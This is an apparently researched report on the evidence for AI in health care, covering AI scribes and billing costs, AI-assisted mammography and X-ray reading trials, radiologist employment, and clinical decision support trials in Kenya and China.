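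Insurers say they are paying more for the same care. Their most detailed evidence is *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of hospital claims from Blue Cross Blue Shield plans. In the 10% of hospitals where coding changed most, the share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8% in mid-2022 to 59.8% in early 2025. At the other hospitals it rose by 4.2 percentage points.

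Wennberg and colleagues then looked at anaemia after childbirth, a diagnosis that raises the price of a maternity stay. In hospitals where the diagnosis grew by more than 30%, it rose from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity admissions, while blood transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. One insurer audited an extreme case, a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5%, and concluded that fewer than a fifth of the cases met the clinical criteria.

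Better record-keeping does not easily explain the audit's findings. The rest of the evidence is more ambiguous. The fast-growing hospitals started well below the 7.9% of maternity admissions that the others coded for anaemia, so about half of their rise could be catching up. Doctors treat milder anaemia with iron, so counting transfusions misses those cases. Most importantly, the researchers did not know which hospitals used AI and inferred its role from the timing. They also studied hospital admissions, whereas the scribe trials took place in outpatient clinics.

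The national totals deserve the same caution. In March 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* put the cost of more aggressive, AI-enabled coding at about $2.3 billion. In September the association published a new estimate of $942 million over two years (LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026)). Companies that sell the tools replied that they are correcting years of under-documentation. The consultancy PwC expects medical costs for employers to rise by 9% in 2027 and names scribes and similar software as one of the largest causes (Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026)).

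Hospitals say their patients are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how ill a hospital's patients are. But the index is based partly on hospitals' own codes, so inflated coding would also raise it. The association's claim that insurers inflate their coding has stronger support. Medicare's advisers reported in 2025 that overcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans.

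The randomised trial in Wisconsin gives the hospitals some support. Professional coders reviewed the diagnosis codes and found them more accurate with the scribe. But this was one trial of one scribe, and a correct diagnosis code does not guarantee a correct visit level. Auditors could settle many such disputes by comparing recordings of visits with the bills, if clinics kept the recordings.

Both sides could be right, because accurate coding can also raise spending. Suppose a complex visit pays $40 more than a simple one, and doctors have been billing five in every hundred complex visits as simple because their notes lacked detail. If a scribe corrects all five, insurers pay $200 more for the same hundred visits. Insurers set their prices when doctors wrote less down, so even accurate corrections raise patients' premiums. Participants at a workshop held by the Peterson institute generally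 favoured lowering the prices of the codes that were being billed more often.

Some insurers have instead begun to cut payments for complex visits across the board. This may hurt doctors who never bought an AI scribe, who are disproportionately in small, rural and independent practices. Price cuts would have the same problem unless insurers aimed them at practices that had sharply increased their use of higher-paying billing codes.

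### Relief, rest and better care

Doctors who use scribes generally say they feel better. In the Wisconsin trial, work exhaustion and detachment from patients fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, though professional fulfilment did not rise by enough to matter. At UCLA, exhaustion fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla on a scale from 0 to 4, but the Nabla result could be due to chance.

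Weaker studies report larger figures. After 30 days with a scribe, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% (*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*), but the study had no control group. Another pilot found no significant change in burnout. Most of its doctors believed they were saving hours a week of work on the health record outside clinic, but even heavy users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, according to computer logs (*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*).

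The time saved probably doesn't explain the relief doctors report. At UCLA, doctors using DAX saved no measurable time but reported at least as much relief as doctors using Nabla. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the *JAMA* study, also thinks the time savings are too small to account for the fall in burnout (Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*). Her colleague Lisa Rotenstein, who has advised a company that sells scribes, says she can now look at her patients and listen without worrying about missing a detail (TechTarget's *AI scribes deliver modest time savings, but still boost clinician experience*). The observers in Singapore found that clinicians' eye contact rose from 69.6% of the consultation to 77.1%. Expectation may also play a part. Doctors know whether they have a scribe, and those who wanted one may report feeling better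 because they got it.

This gives health systems a reason not to fill every saved minute with appointments. In an editorial on the *JAMA* study, researchers at the insurer Kaiser Permanente warned that systems that do so "risk squandering the benefits of time savings", and asked whether patients end up healthier. A primary care doctor with 27 spare minutes might use them to ask about a symptom that a patient was too embarrassed to raise. But at a hospital with a year-long queue, the patients still waiting may benefit most from those minutes.

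Rest could also add capacity if it keeps doctors in their jobs. Half a visit a week from each of 58 clinicians comes to about 28 visits, which is one clinician's weekly load. If AI scribes kept one clinician in 58 from leaving, they would preserve as much care as all the extra visits in the *JAMA* study. The trials at UCLA and in Wisconsin were too short to show whether this happens, lasting two months and 24 weeks.

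## AI reading of medical images

Imaging software helps detect disease, whereas an AI scribe records what a doctor has found. Researchers have tested one breast-screening tool in a trial of more than 100,000 women.

Software can help read scans in four main ways. It can mark suspicious areas on an image that a radiologist then reads in full. It can reorder the queue so that a scan with a likely brain bleed goes to the top. It can replace one of the two radiologists who usually read each mammogram in European breast screening. It can also clear scans that look normal without a human reading them.

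These arrangements save different amounts of work. Suppose a service screens 100 women and two radiologists read each mammogram, making 200 readings. If the software only marks or reorders the mammograms, radiologists still do all 200 readings. If it replaces one of the two readers, they do 100. If it clears 60 mammograms and two radiologists read each of the rest, they do 80.

Marking and reordering can add work. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says such tools can slow down radiologists, who have to work out which alerts are false. Andrew Moriarity, who heads a radiology group in Michigan, made the same complaint to Issue Number One, a news site at the City University of New York's journalism school.

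Extra work can be worthwhile if it finds more disease. In a colonoscopy, a doctor steers a camera through the bowel and may get only one chance to notice a growth. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial of 685 patients in which software marked possible growths on the live video. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. The gain was mostly in adenomas smaller than a centimetre, and the trial did not measure whether fewer patients later developed bowel cancer.

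### The Swedish breast screening trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used AI to mark images and partly replace the second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers led from Lund University randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's public screening programme to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. They excluded 19 women from the analysis.

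In the AI group, commercial software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Radiologists did 44.2% less reading in the AI group, about what the design would produce. If one woman in ten scores 10 and has her scan read twice, while the others have theirs read once, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, which is 45% fewer. A service that keeps one human reader for every scan cannot cut readings by more than half.

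Radiologists also found more cancers with the AI, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 in the other group. The increase was 29%, with a confidence interval of 9% to 51%, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Radiologists in both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so false alarms did not increase. By contrast, older computer-aided detection in American clinics increased false alarms without finding more cancer.

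### Interval cancers and the 12% claim

Finding more cancers at screening is reassuring only if radiologists with less help do not miss others. Researchers check for missed cancers by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening, or within two years of the last one. Some interval cancers grow quickly between screenings, and others were visible on the earlier mammogram but radiologists missed them. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening.

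Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final MASAI results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women (82 cases), and the other group had 1.76 (93 cases). The ratio of these rates is 0.88, and many reports announced a 12% reduction, including Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). The ASCO Post's headline, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, gives no figure but also presents the reduction as established.

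The trial does not establish that reduction. The researchers designed it to test non-inferiority with a margin of 20%, so the AI would pass only if the data ruled out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio was 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI narrowly passed. To show a reduction, the whole interval would have had to lie below 1. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

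The difference of 11 interval cancers could be due to chance, because two groups of this size with identical risks would often differ by a dozen. The absolute difference was 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. If AI does prevent 12% of interval cancers, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

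Gommers and colleagues also found fewer interval cancers of the more dangerous kinds in the AI group: 75 invasive cancers compared with 89, and 38 larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced compared with 48. They report these differences descriptively, without testing them statistically. The results are encouraging, but the counts are even smaller, so chance could more easily explain the differences. The trial gives health services good grounds to expect that AI can save reading time without many more missed cancers, but weaker evidence that fewer women will have a cancer missed.

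### Were the extra cancers worth finding?

Screening can cause harm through overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer so slow-growing that it would never have troubled the woman. She may then have unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. Based on the MASAI rates, radiologists found about 75 more cancers at screening in the AI group, roughly 340 against 265, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the women were randomly assigned, both groups probably had about the same number of cancers to find. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening or never found at all.

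In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel interprets the extra cancers as a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, the kind that screening is meant to catch early. But overdiagnosed cancers are usually small too, so size alone cannot rule out overdiagnosis. Later screening rounds could help. If the AI led to earlier diagnoses, radiologists should find fewer cancers in that group in the next round, whereas an excess that never shrinks would suggest overdiagnosis.

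The same uncertainty affects the much-quoted result for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. These figures match the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so every harmless cancer found at screening raises sensitivity. Even if the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group (93), its sensitivity would have been above 78%.

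Sánchez points out that none of the MASAI analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is a very good substitute for mortality. Her argument is a reasonable one for counting interval cancers, but it supports a claim of fewer deaths only if the interval cancer rate has fallen.

The trial also took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, as Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain. American clinics often use three-dimensional mammography and screen women more frequently, according to UCLA Health's *AI may help identify breast cancers missed by mammograms*. They also usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so they would not get MASAI's main saving in work. Topol, an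 American cardiologist who writes about medical AI, expects clinics with a single reader to save much work only if AI takes over the lowest-risk scans.

Newer software may not help find more of the cancers that screening misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a later one on past mammograms. The later version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had already found at screening, up from 87.1%. It gave that score to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the earlier version.

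Other studies also report that AI helps radiologists find cancer, but how much it helps is less certain. In Germany's PRAIM study of 463,094 women, radiologists used AI for 56.3% of cases and found more cancers with it, while recalling no more women, according to Inside Precision Medicine. The study did not assign women at random. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined PRAIM with four other non-randomised studies and found 22% more cancers with AI. Its combined estimate from three trials, which were either randomised or paired (the same scans read with and without AI), was 13% more cancers, with an interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. The interval is wide partly because the review included only three such trials, and its search ended before the next large one appeared.

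### Scans that no human reads

That trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), went further than MASAI. A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot enrolled 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024 and assessed every mammogram in two ways. In one, two radiologists read it without AI. In the other, software scored it, and a low score meant it was recorded as normal with no human reading. Two radiologists with AI support read the rest.

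The AI pathway reduced reading work by 63.6%, more than is possible when a human reads every scan. It found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3. But it recalled 5.5% of women for more tests, compared with 4.8%, and this recall rate failed the trial's non-inferiority test. (Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, wrongly reports that it passed.) For every 1,000 women, the AI pathway found one more cancer and recalled seven more women, six of whom did not have cancer. The increases came from ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. With three-dimensional mammograms, cancer detection and recalls stayed about the same, while reading work fell by 65.5%.

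In the Spanish trial, two radiologists still read every scan, as usual. That protected the women and let the team count the cancers that radiologists caught but the software would have cleared. It also means the trial cannot show whether women have more interval cancers when no radiologist reads their scans. Answering that would require a trial that randomly assigns some women to a group in which software alone reads low-scoring scans. The trial would also have to follow all the women for years, as the MASAI researchers did.

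Some companies already have a CE mark, the certificate that allows a product to be sold in Europe, for software that reports normal medical images without a radiologist. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) says that Vara obtained one for mammograms in September 2026. Oxipit had earlier obtained the first such certificate for chest X-rays with no abnormality. The certificate does not oblige any screening programme to use a product this way, and national law may forbid it. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that British radiation rules require a human to sign every report.

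Nash and colleagues explain why British hospitals might want the rule changed. Chest X-rays make up about 40% of diagnostic imaging, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. But software set to miss almost no abnormal X-rays leaves many normal ones for radiologists to read. In the studies they cite, systems that caught more than 99% of abnormal X-rays recognised only 28% to 67% of normal ones. If 600 of every 1,000 chest X-rays were normal, software that caught 99% of the 400 abnormal ones would clear 4 of them by mistake and correctly clear between 168 and 402 normal ones. Radiologists would then read 17% to 41% fewer X-rays.

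Those four mistakes need to be compared with what radiologists miss, and Nash and colleagues propose requiring autonomous software to match the standards set for human reporting. A correct reading can also mislead. If the woman with the three-week cough had smoked all her life and was losing weight, she might need a CT scan even after a normal X-ray. Software that analyses only the image will not suggest one, though a radiologist who reads the request form may.

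Hospitals would also find errors harder to notice. Today they can audit radiologists by comparing reports, but a scan that nobody has read has no radiologist's report to compare. Radiologists could read a random sample of the scans the software clears, but they might not read enough to notice a change in its error rate. If the software cleared 10,000 X-rays and got 20 wrong, a 5% sample would contain one mistake on average, so an auditor could easily miss a doubling of the error rate. Nash and colleagues add that radiologists left with only the difficult scans may tire sooner, and that trainees need to see many normal X-rays to learn what normal looks like.

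Replacing the second reader is an intermediate step. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services. In a simulation, using it as the second reader cut reading time by 32% and raised the number of cancers found by 17.7%. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting its results affect care, and had to reset its thresholds because the new mammograms differed from the old ones.

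### Hinton's forecast and radiologists' jobs

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because he thought AI would do a better job within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, American hospitals cannot find enough radiologists. The number of radiologists has grown by about 10% in that time, and their average pay rose 9% in a year to reach $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In May 2026 there were 7,469 openings, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in 2025. Hinton has since said that he meant only the analysis of images, and that radiologists will work with AI.

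The researcher Deena Mousa gives three main reasons why AI hasn't replaced radiologists in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Two of them are that software often does worse in hospitals than on the tests its developers chose, and that rules and insurance keep a human in place. The FDA sets much stricter requirements for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one. Medicare pays for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final interpretation. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone, and one calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

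Mousa's remaining explanation is about the job itself. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors, teaching and checking requests. The formula 1/(1 − *fs*), which set a ceiling on what a scribe can add, applies here too. If interpretation takes 36% of a radiologist's time and AI removes 44% of it, as in MASAI, then

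1/(1 − 0.36 × 0.44) = 1.19

If AI reduced the reading work for every kind of scan as much as it did for Swedish mammograms, a radiologist could handle at most 19% more patients. That estimate is generous because most scans, unlike those mammograms, have only one reader to begin with. Even if software did all the interpretation, the maximum increase would be only 56%.

However, the 36% may be out of date. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little but read scans. For someone who spends 80% of the day on interpretation, the same 44% saving would raise the ceiling to 54%. AI is therefore likely to affect remote reading companies well before it affects hospital departments.

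Faster reading also leads to more scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive on X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. Digital systems also roughly halved the median wait for an X-ray report, from 76 hours to 38, for patients discharged from emergency departments. Doctors order more scans when results come back sooner, which partly explains why the number of scans per insured patient in the United States rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Some of the extra scans helped patients and some did not, so the increase does not prove that care improved.

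Demand has kept growing for other reasons too, including an ageing population and doctors' fear of lawsuits. Radiology caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. At that rate, growth would use up a 19% gain in capacity in about five years.

People who still expect Hinton to be right about jobs reply that employment figures lag behind what AI can do. The figures up to 2025 mostly reflect tools that look for one condition at a time, and only about 30% of American radiologists routinely used AI that year. Newer software covers more of the job. Blake describes a product that checks a single CT scan for 14 conditions. In one large study of chest X-rays, reviewers accepted 70.5% of reports drafted by AI and 73.3% of those by radiologists, according to *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*. The Vancouver experience may be a poor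 guide to software that can read scans, because digital images only made radiologists faster.

This reply has merit because much of the demand for radiologists now depends on payment rules and insurance contracts, which governments and insurers can change faster than hospitals can train doctors. Unlike Hinton's forecast, however, it gives no timeframe for job losses.

The clearest sign of a change would be a fall in radiologists' pay or numbers while the number of scans kept rising. If scans fell too, the cause might only be that insurers were paying for fewer of them. The change should appear first at remote reading companies, as lower prices per scan and less hiring. Vacancies filling faster would be another sign, but fewer applications for training posts would be ambiguous, since students may stay away because they believe the forecast. If Medicare agreed to pay for readings that no physician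 has checked, or malpractice insurers agreed to cover them, that would remove the main barriers Mousa describes, and employment could then fall faster than its past record suggests.

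## AI advice to clinicians during care

Imaging software interprets scans, while clinical decision support covers the rest of the consultation. It gives feedback on what the clinician has entered in the patient's record, usually while the patient is still there.

Good advice can improve many consultations and still help few patients. Suppose software spots a real mistake in 300 of every 1,000 consultations, clinicians correct half of those mistakes, and one in 30 of the corrected mistakes would have harmed the patient. A review of the notes would find 150 better consultations, but a count of harmed patients would find only five fewer. Most trials of decision support fit this pattern, though one large trial in stroke care found a clear benefit to patients.

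### Rules, predictions and language models

The oldest systems apply rules people have written. A rule might recommend a chest X-ray for any smoker over 40 who has coughed for three weeks. The doctor can see why the advice appeared, and a committee can check the rule against the guideline. But the software needs the patient's smoking history in a field it can search, and someone has to write a rule for every situation.

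Penda Health, which runs the Nairobi clinics in the Kenyan trial, introduced such rules in 2019–20. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from the national level of 40% to more than 90%, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Penda was running other quality programmes at the time, and the rules covered only some common conditions. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) cites meta-analyses in which traditional systems brought only small to moderate improvements in prescribing, test ordering and vaccination, and small, inconsistent improvements in patients' health.

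Predictive systems estimate a patient's risk from patterns in past records. A system might put a coughing patient's chance of lung cancer at 3%, but the doctor must still decide what to do next. Some sepsis warnings have also done much worse in hospitals than in their developers' tests. Predictions seem to work better when they come with an obvious action. In an American study of 20,506 patients, software used predictions to prompt clinicians to talk with seriously ill patients about their care, and the share of patients with a recorded conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%, according to the review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a trial that will count cardiac arrests and also record what staff do after an alert, such as calling the intensive care team.

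A language model can work from ordinary sentences, so nobody has to anticipate each case. If the woman's note mentions blood and the doctor has not ordered an X-ray, the model can point out the mismatch. It can also comment on a rash or a sprained ankle in the next consultation. Because the model covers so many cases, nobody has checked each piece of advice beforehand. It also depends on the note, so if the doctor never asked about blood, it can at most suggest the question.

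### Penda's tool and the 2025 study

Penda's language-model tool, AI Consult, runs whenever a clinical officer fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis, and moves to another. The software sends the record to OpenAI's GPT-4o with instructions that include a summary of the relevant guidelines and examples of good answers. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer can keep the original plan.

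Penda took several attempts to find the right time to run the model. An early version ran only when officers clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the model when an officer sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda also relaxed the threshold for red alerts about incomplete patient histories, because the model raised too many.

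Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the officers in 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians review the records of 5,666 visits, chosen at random from nearly 40,000, without knowing which officers had the AI. In the study's last seven weeks, officers with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

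When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and only 38.5% of patients answered the questions. If the difference is real, the AI prevented about 14 treatment errors for each additional patient who felt better. Reviewers apparently found a treatment error in more than half of visits without the AI, yet about 96% of the patients who answered were feeling better. Most of these errors evidently did little harm within eight days, although an unnecessary antibiotic or a missed case of diabetes may do harm later.

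The reviewers often disagreed. When two physicians read the same record, their agreement on whether it contained an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference, so it does not undermine the main finding. A greater concern is that errors in taking the patient's history fell the most, by 32%, and an officer can satisfy an alert about the history by writing a fuller note.

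OpenAI paid for the study, recruited the reviewers and took part in the analysis, so it had an interest in the result. The later trial, which the Gates Foundation funded, used a separate panel of Kenyan family physicians and also found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes. The evidence that the notes improved is therefore fairly strong.

The tool did little until Penda's managers pushed officers to use it. Penda ran the model in the background for officers without access, hiding the alerts, so it could compare how often each group finished a visit with a serious problem unresolved. At first the figure was 35–40% in both groups. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached officers individually and told them how they ranked against their peers. The figure fell to 20% among officers with the AI and stayed at 40% among the rest. Treatment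 errors fell by only 4.3% in the first month, which could be due to chance, compared with 12.7% afterwards. Penda also made the software faster and changed the model's instructions during that first month, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the coaching.

Officers also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the model's first response to at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and barely changed in the other group.

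The colours were a rough guide. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the final colour for the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. A red alert was therefore worth reading, but neither red nor green was conclusive. For the choice of tests, the colours did not track the reviewers' judgements at all.

### The randomised trial in the same clinics

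Agweyu and colleagues' trial, published in June 2026, tested almost the same tool with a firmer measure of health. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered a harm such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and lost touch with only 90. Two physicians separately judged each reported event.

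The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI, but the adjusted estimate suggested a benefit of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients (range: 13 fewer to one more). The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

For particular conditions, the notes improved more than the care did. Officers using the AI prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients, compared with 79% without it, and reviewers judged antibiotic use correct in fewer than half of cases in each group. With or without the AI, officers tested only about one in twenty patients they had classed as at risk of diabetes. Spending on antibiotics fell slightly, perhaps because officers chose cheaper drugs.

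Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better than GPT-4o, but a better model might not have changed much. Their experts already approved of most of the red-alert advice, and officers seldom followed it in full, so there was more to gain from getting officers to act on good advice than from improving the advice.

The trial may understate what the tool can do. It added no incentives to use the AI, whereas coaching had made a big difference earlier that year. It also began four days after the earlier rollout ended, in mostly the same clinics, so some officers in the control group may already have learned from the alerts. Penda audits its officers regularly, which leaves less room for improvement than in a typical Kenyan clinic. But a clinic without Penda's managers and computer systems might struggle to use the tool at all. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda,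 and OpenAI gave the company computing credits to develop the tool, though OpenAI had no part in the trial.

### Stroke care in 77 Chinese hospitals

The clearest benefit to patients was in GOLDEN BRIDGE II, a trial of decision support for ischaemic stroke, in which a blockage cuts off blood to part of the brain. Drugs can lower survivors' risk of another stroke or a heart attack, and the best drug depends partly on what caused the first stroke, such as a clot from the heart or a narrowed artery. The software analysed brain scans, suggested the cause and recommended treatment from the guidelines.

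*Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports results for 21,603 patients admitted within seven days of their first symptoms. The researchers assigned 38 hospitals to use the software and 39 to provide usual care. Neurologists at the hospitals using the software had a two-week introduction to it before enrolling patients, according to NeurologyLive.

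Within three months, 2.9% of patients in the AI group had another stroke or a heart attack, or died of vascular disease, compared with 3.9% in the other group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of these events in the two groups, was 0.74, with a confidence interval of 0.58 to 0.93. Hospitals avoided one event for about every 95 patients they treated with the software. By 12 months the rates were 4.0% and 5.5%, or one event avoided for every 68 patients. Bleeding, the main danger of drugs that prevent clots, did not differ significantly between the groups.

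Disability and deaths from all causes did not differ significantly either. NeuroNews' *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025) reported a fall in deaths, based on a conference presentation, but the published paper does not support this. In figures the researchers presented in 2024, 11.8% of patients in the AI group were disabled or dead at three months, compared with 9.6% in the other group. After adjustment, the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.97 to 1.59, so chance could explain the gap. Alternatively, the hospitals with the software may have admitted patients with worse strokes. Still, preventing strokes should reduce disability at least slightly, and a physician who rated Zhang and colleagues' paper for McMaster University also found this combination of results odd.

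It is also unclear how the software prevented so many vascular events. The researchers scored hospitals on 13 recommended steps in stroke care, eight early in the stay and five at discharge (DAIC's *International Stroke Conference Researcher Finds AI-based System Helped Guide Treatment* (2024)). Patients in the AI group received 91.4% of the steps for which they were eligible, compared with 89.8% in the other group. Each patient was eligible for between seven and eight steps, so the AI group received about 12 extra steps per 100 patients. Those 12 steps would have to account for one fewer vascular event per 100 patients, but few of the recommended steps are likely to prevent an event in one of every 12 patients who receive them.

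The software may have helped in ways the score doesn't measure, such as matching the drug to the cause of the stroke. The training may also have made neurologists more careful. A less favorable explanation, which BMJ Group lists among the trial's limits, is that the hospitals differed in their care and in how they followed patients up after discharge. Random assignment makes a large difference less likely, but it can still happen with only 77 hospitals. The funders included a company, Beijing Ande Yizhi Technology, and several Chinese government bodies.

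This is good evidence that the software prevented strokes and heart attacks in these hospitals, but weaker evidence of how large the effect was. The result may not apply in countries with different stroke services.

### Why only one trial found a clear benefit

The estimated effects of the stroke software and the Kenyan tool are almost the same size, so the results don't show that the first worked and the second did not. The stroke software reduced the rate of vascular events by 26%, and the Kenyan tool reduced the odds of treatment failure by 23%. The stroke estimate is more precise because GOLDEN BRIDGE II recorded 736 events and the Kenyan trial 196, and a trial's power to detect a difference depends mainly on how many events it records. The stroke result is also more trustworthy because its raw and adjusted figures show an effect in the same direction.

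The stroke trial recorded more events than the Kenyan study partly because it had more than twice as many patients. Its patients were also at higher risk, with 3.9% of the control group having an event, compared with 2.0% in Kenya. Much of the Kenyan officers' work was treating infections, and most of those patients would have recovered whatever the officer did.

The results also depended on how soon correcting a mistake could help patients. The right drug at discharge can prevent a second stroke within weeks, so a patient may benefit before a three-month follow-up ends. The Kenyan clinics had wide gaps between guidelines and practice, especially in testing for diabetes, but closing them would prevent heart attacks and kidney failure years later. The tool did not close those gaps, and a 14-day follow-up would have been too short to detect the benefit if it had.

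The stroke hospitals were already carrying out about 90% of the recommended steps, so they had a smaller gap to close. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to how much patients will gain. A health system would do better to use decision support for conditions in which clinicians often omit a treatment that works quickly.

### How many patients a trial needs

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Few tools that comment on a consultation could do that. To detect a fall in the failure rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

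*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, the numerator is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0177), or 0.293, and the denominator is 0.000004, so each group needs about 73,000 patients. The Kenyan researchers multiplied by 1.5 to allow for clustering by clinician, and the last column of the table includes the same adjustment.

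| Fall in the rate of events | Patients per group | With the allowance for clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% (the Kenyan trial's target) | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% (close to its adjusted estimate) | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 110,000 |
| 3.9% to 2.9% (the stroke trial's result) | 5,200 | 7,700 |

The Kenyan trial had about 4,700 patients in each group, enough for the first row but not the second. The stroke trial had more than 10,500, well above what the last row requires. *Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) set the sample size to detect a 26% reduction, the same reduction the trial later found.

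Enrolling more patients at Penda would not be enough to detect a fall to 1.8%. An allowance of 1.5 for clustering, with about 90 patients per officer, implies that ρ, the measure of how alike one officer's patients are, is about 0.0056. The effective sample cannot exceed the number of officers divided by ρ, however many patients each officer sees. For Penda's 103 officers that limit is about 18,000, but the trial would need an effective sample of 146,000. That would take roughly 2,400 officers with 90 patients each.

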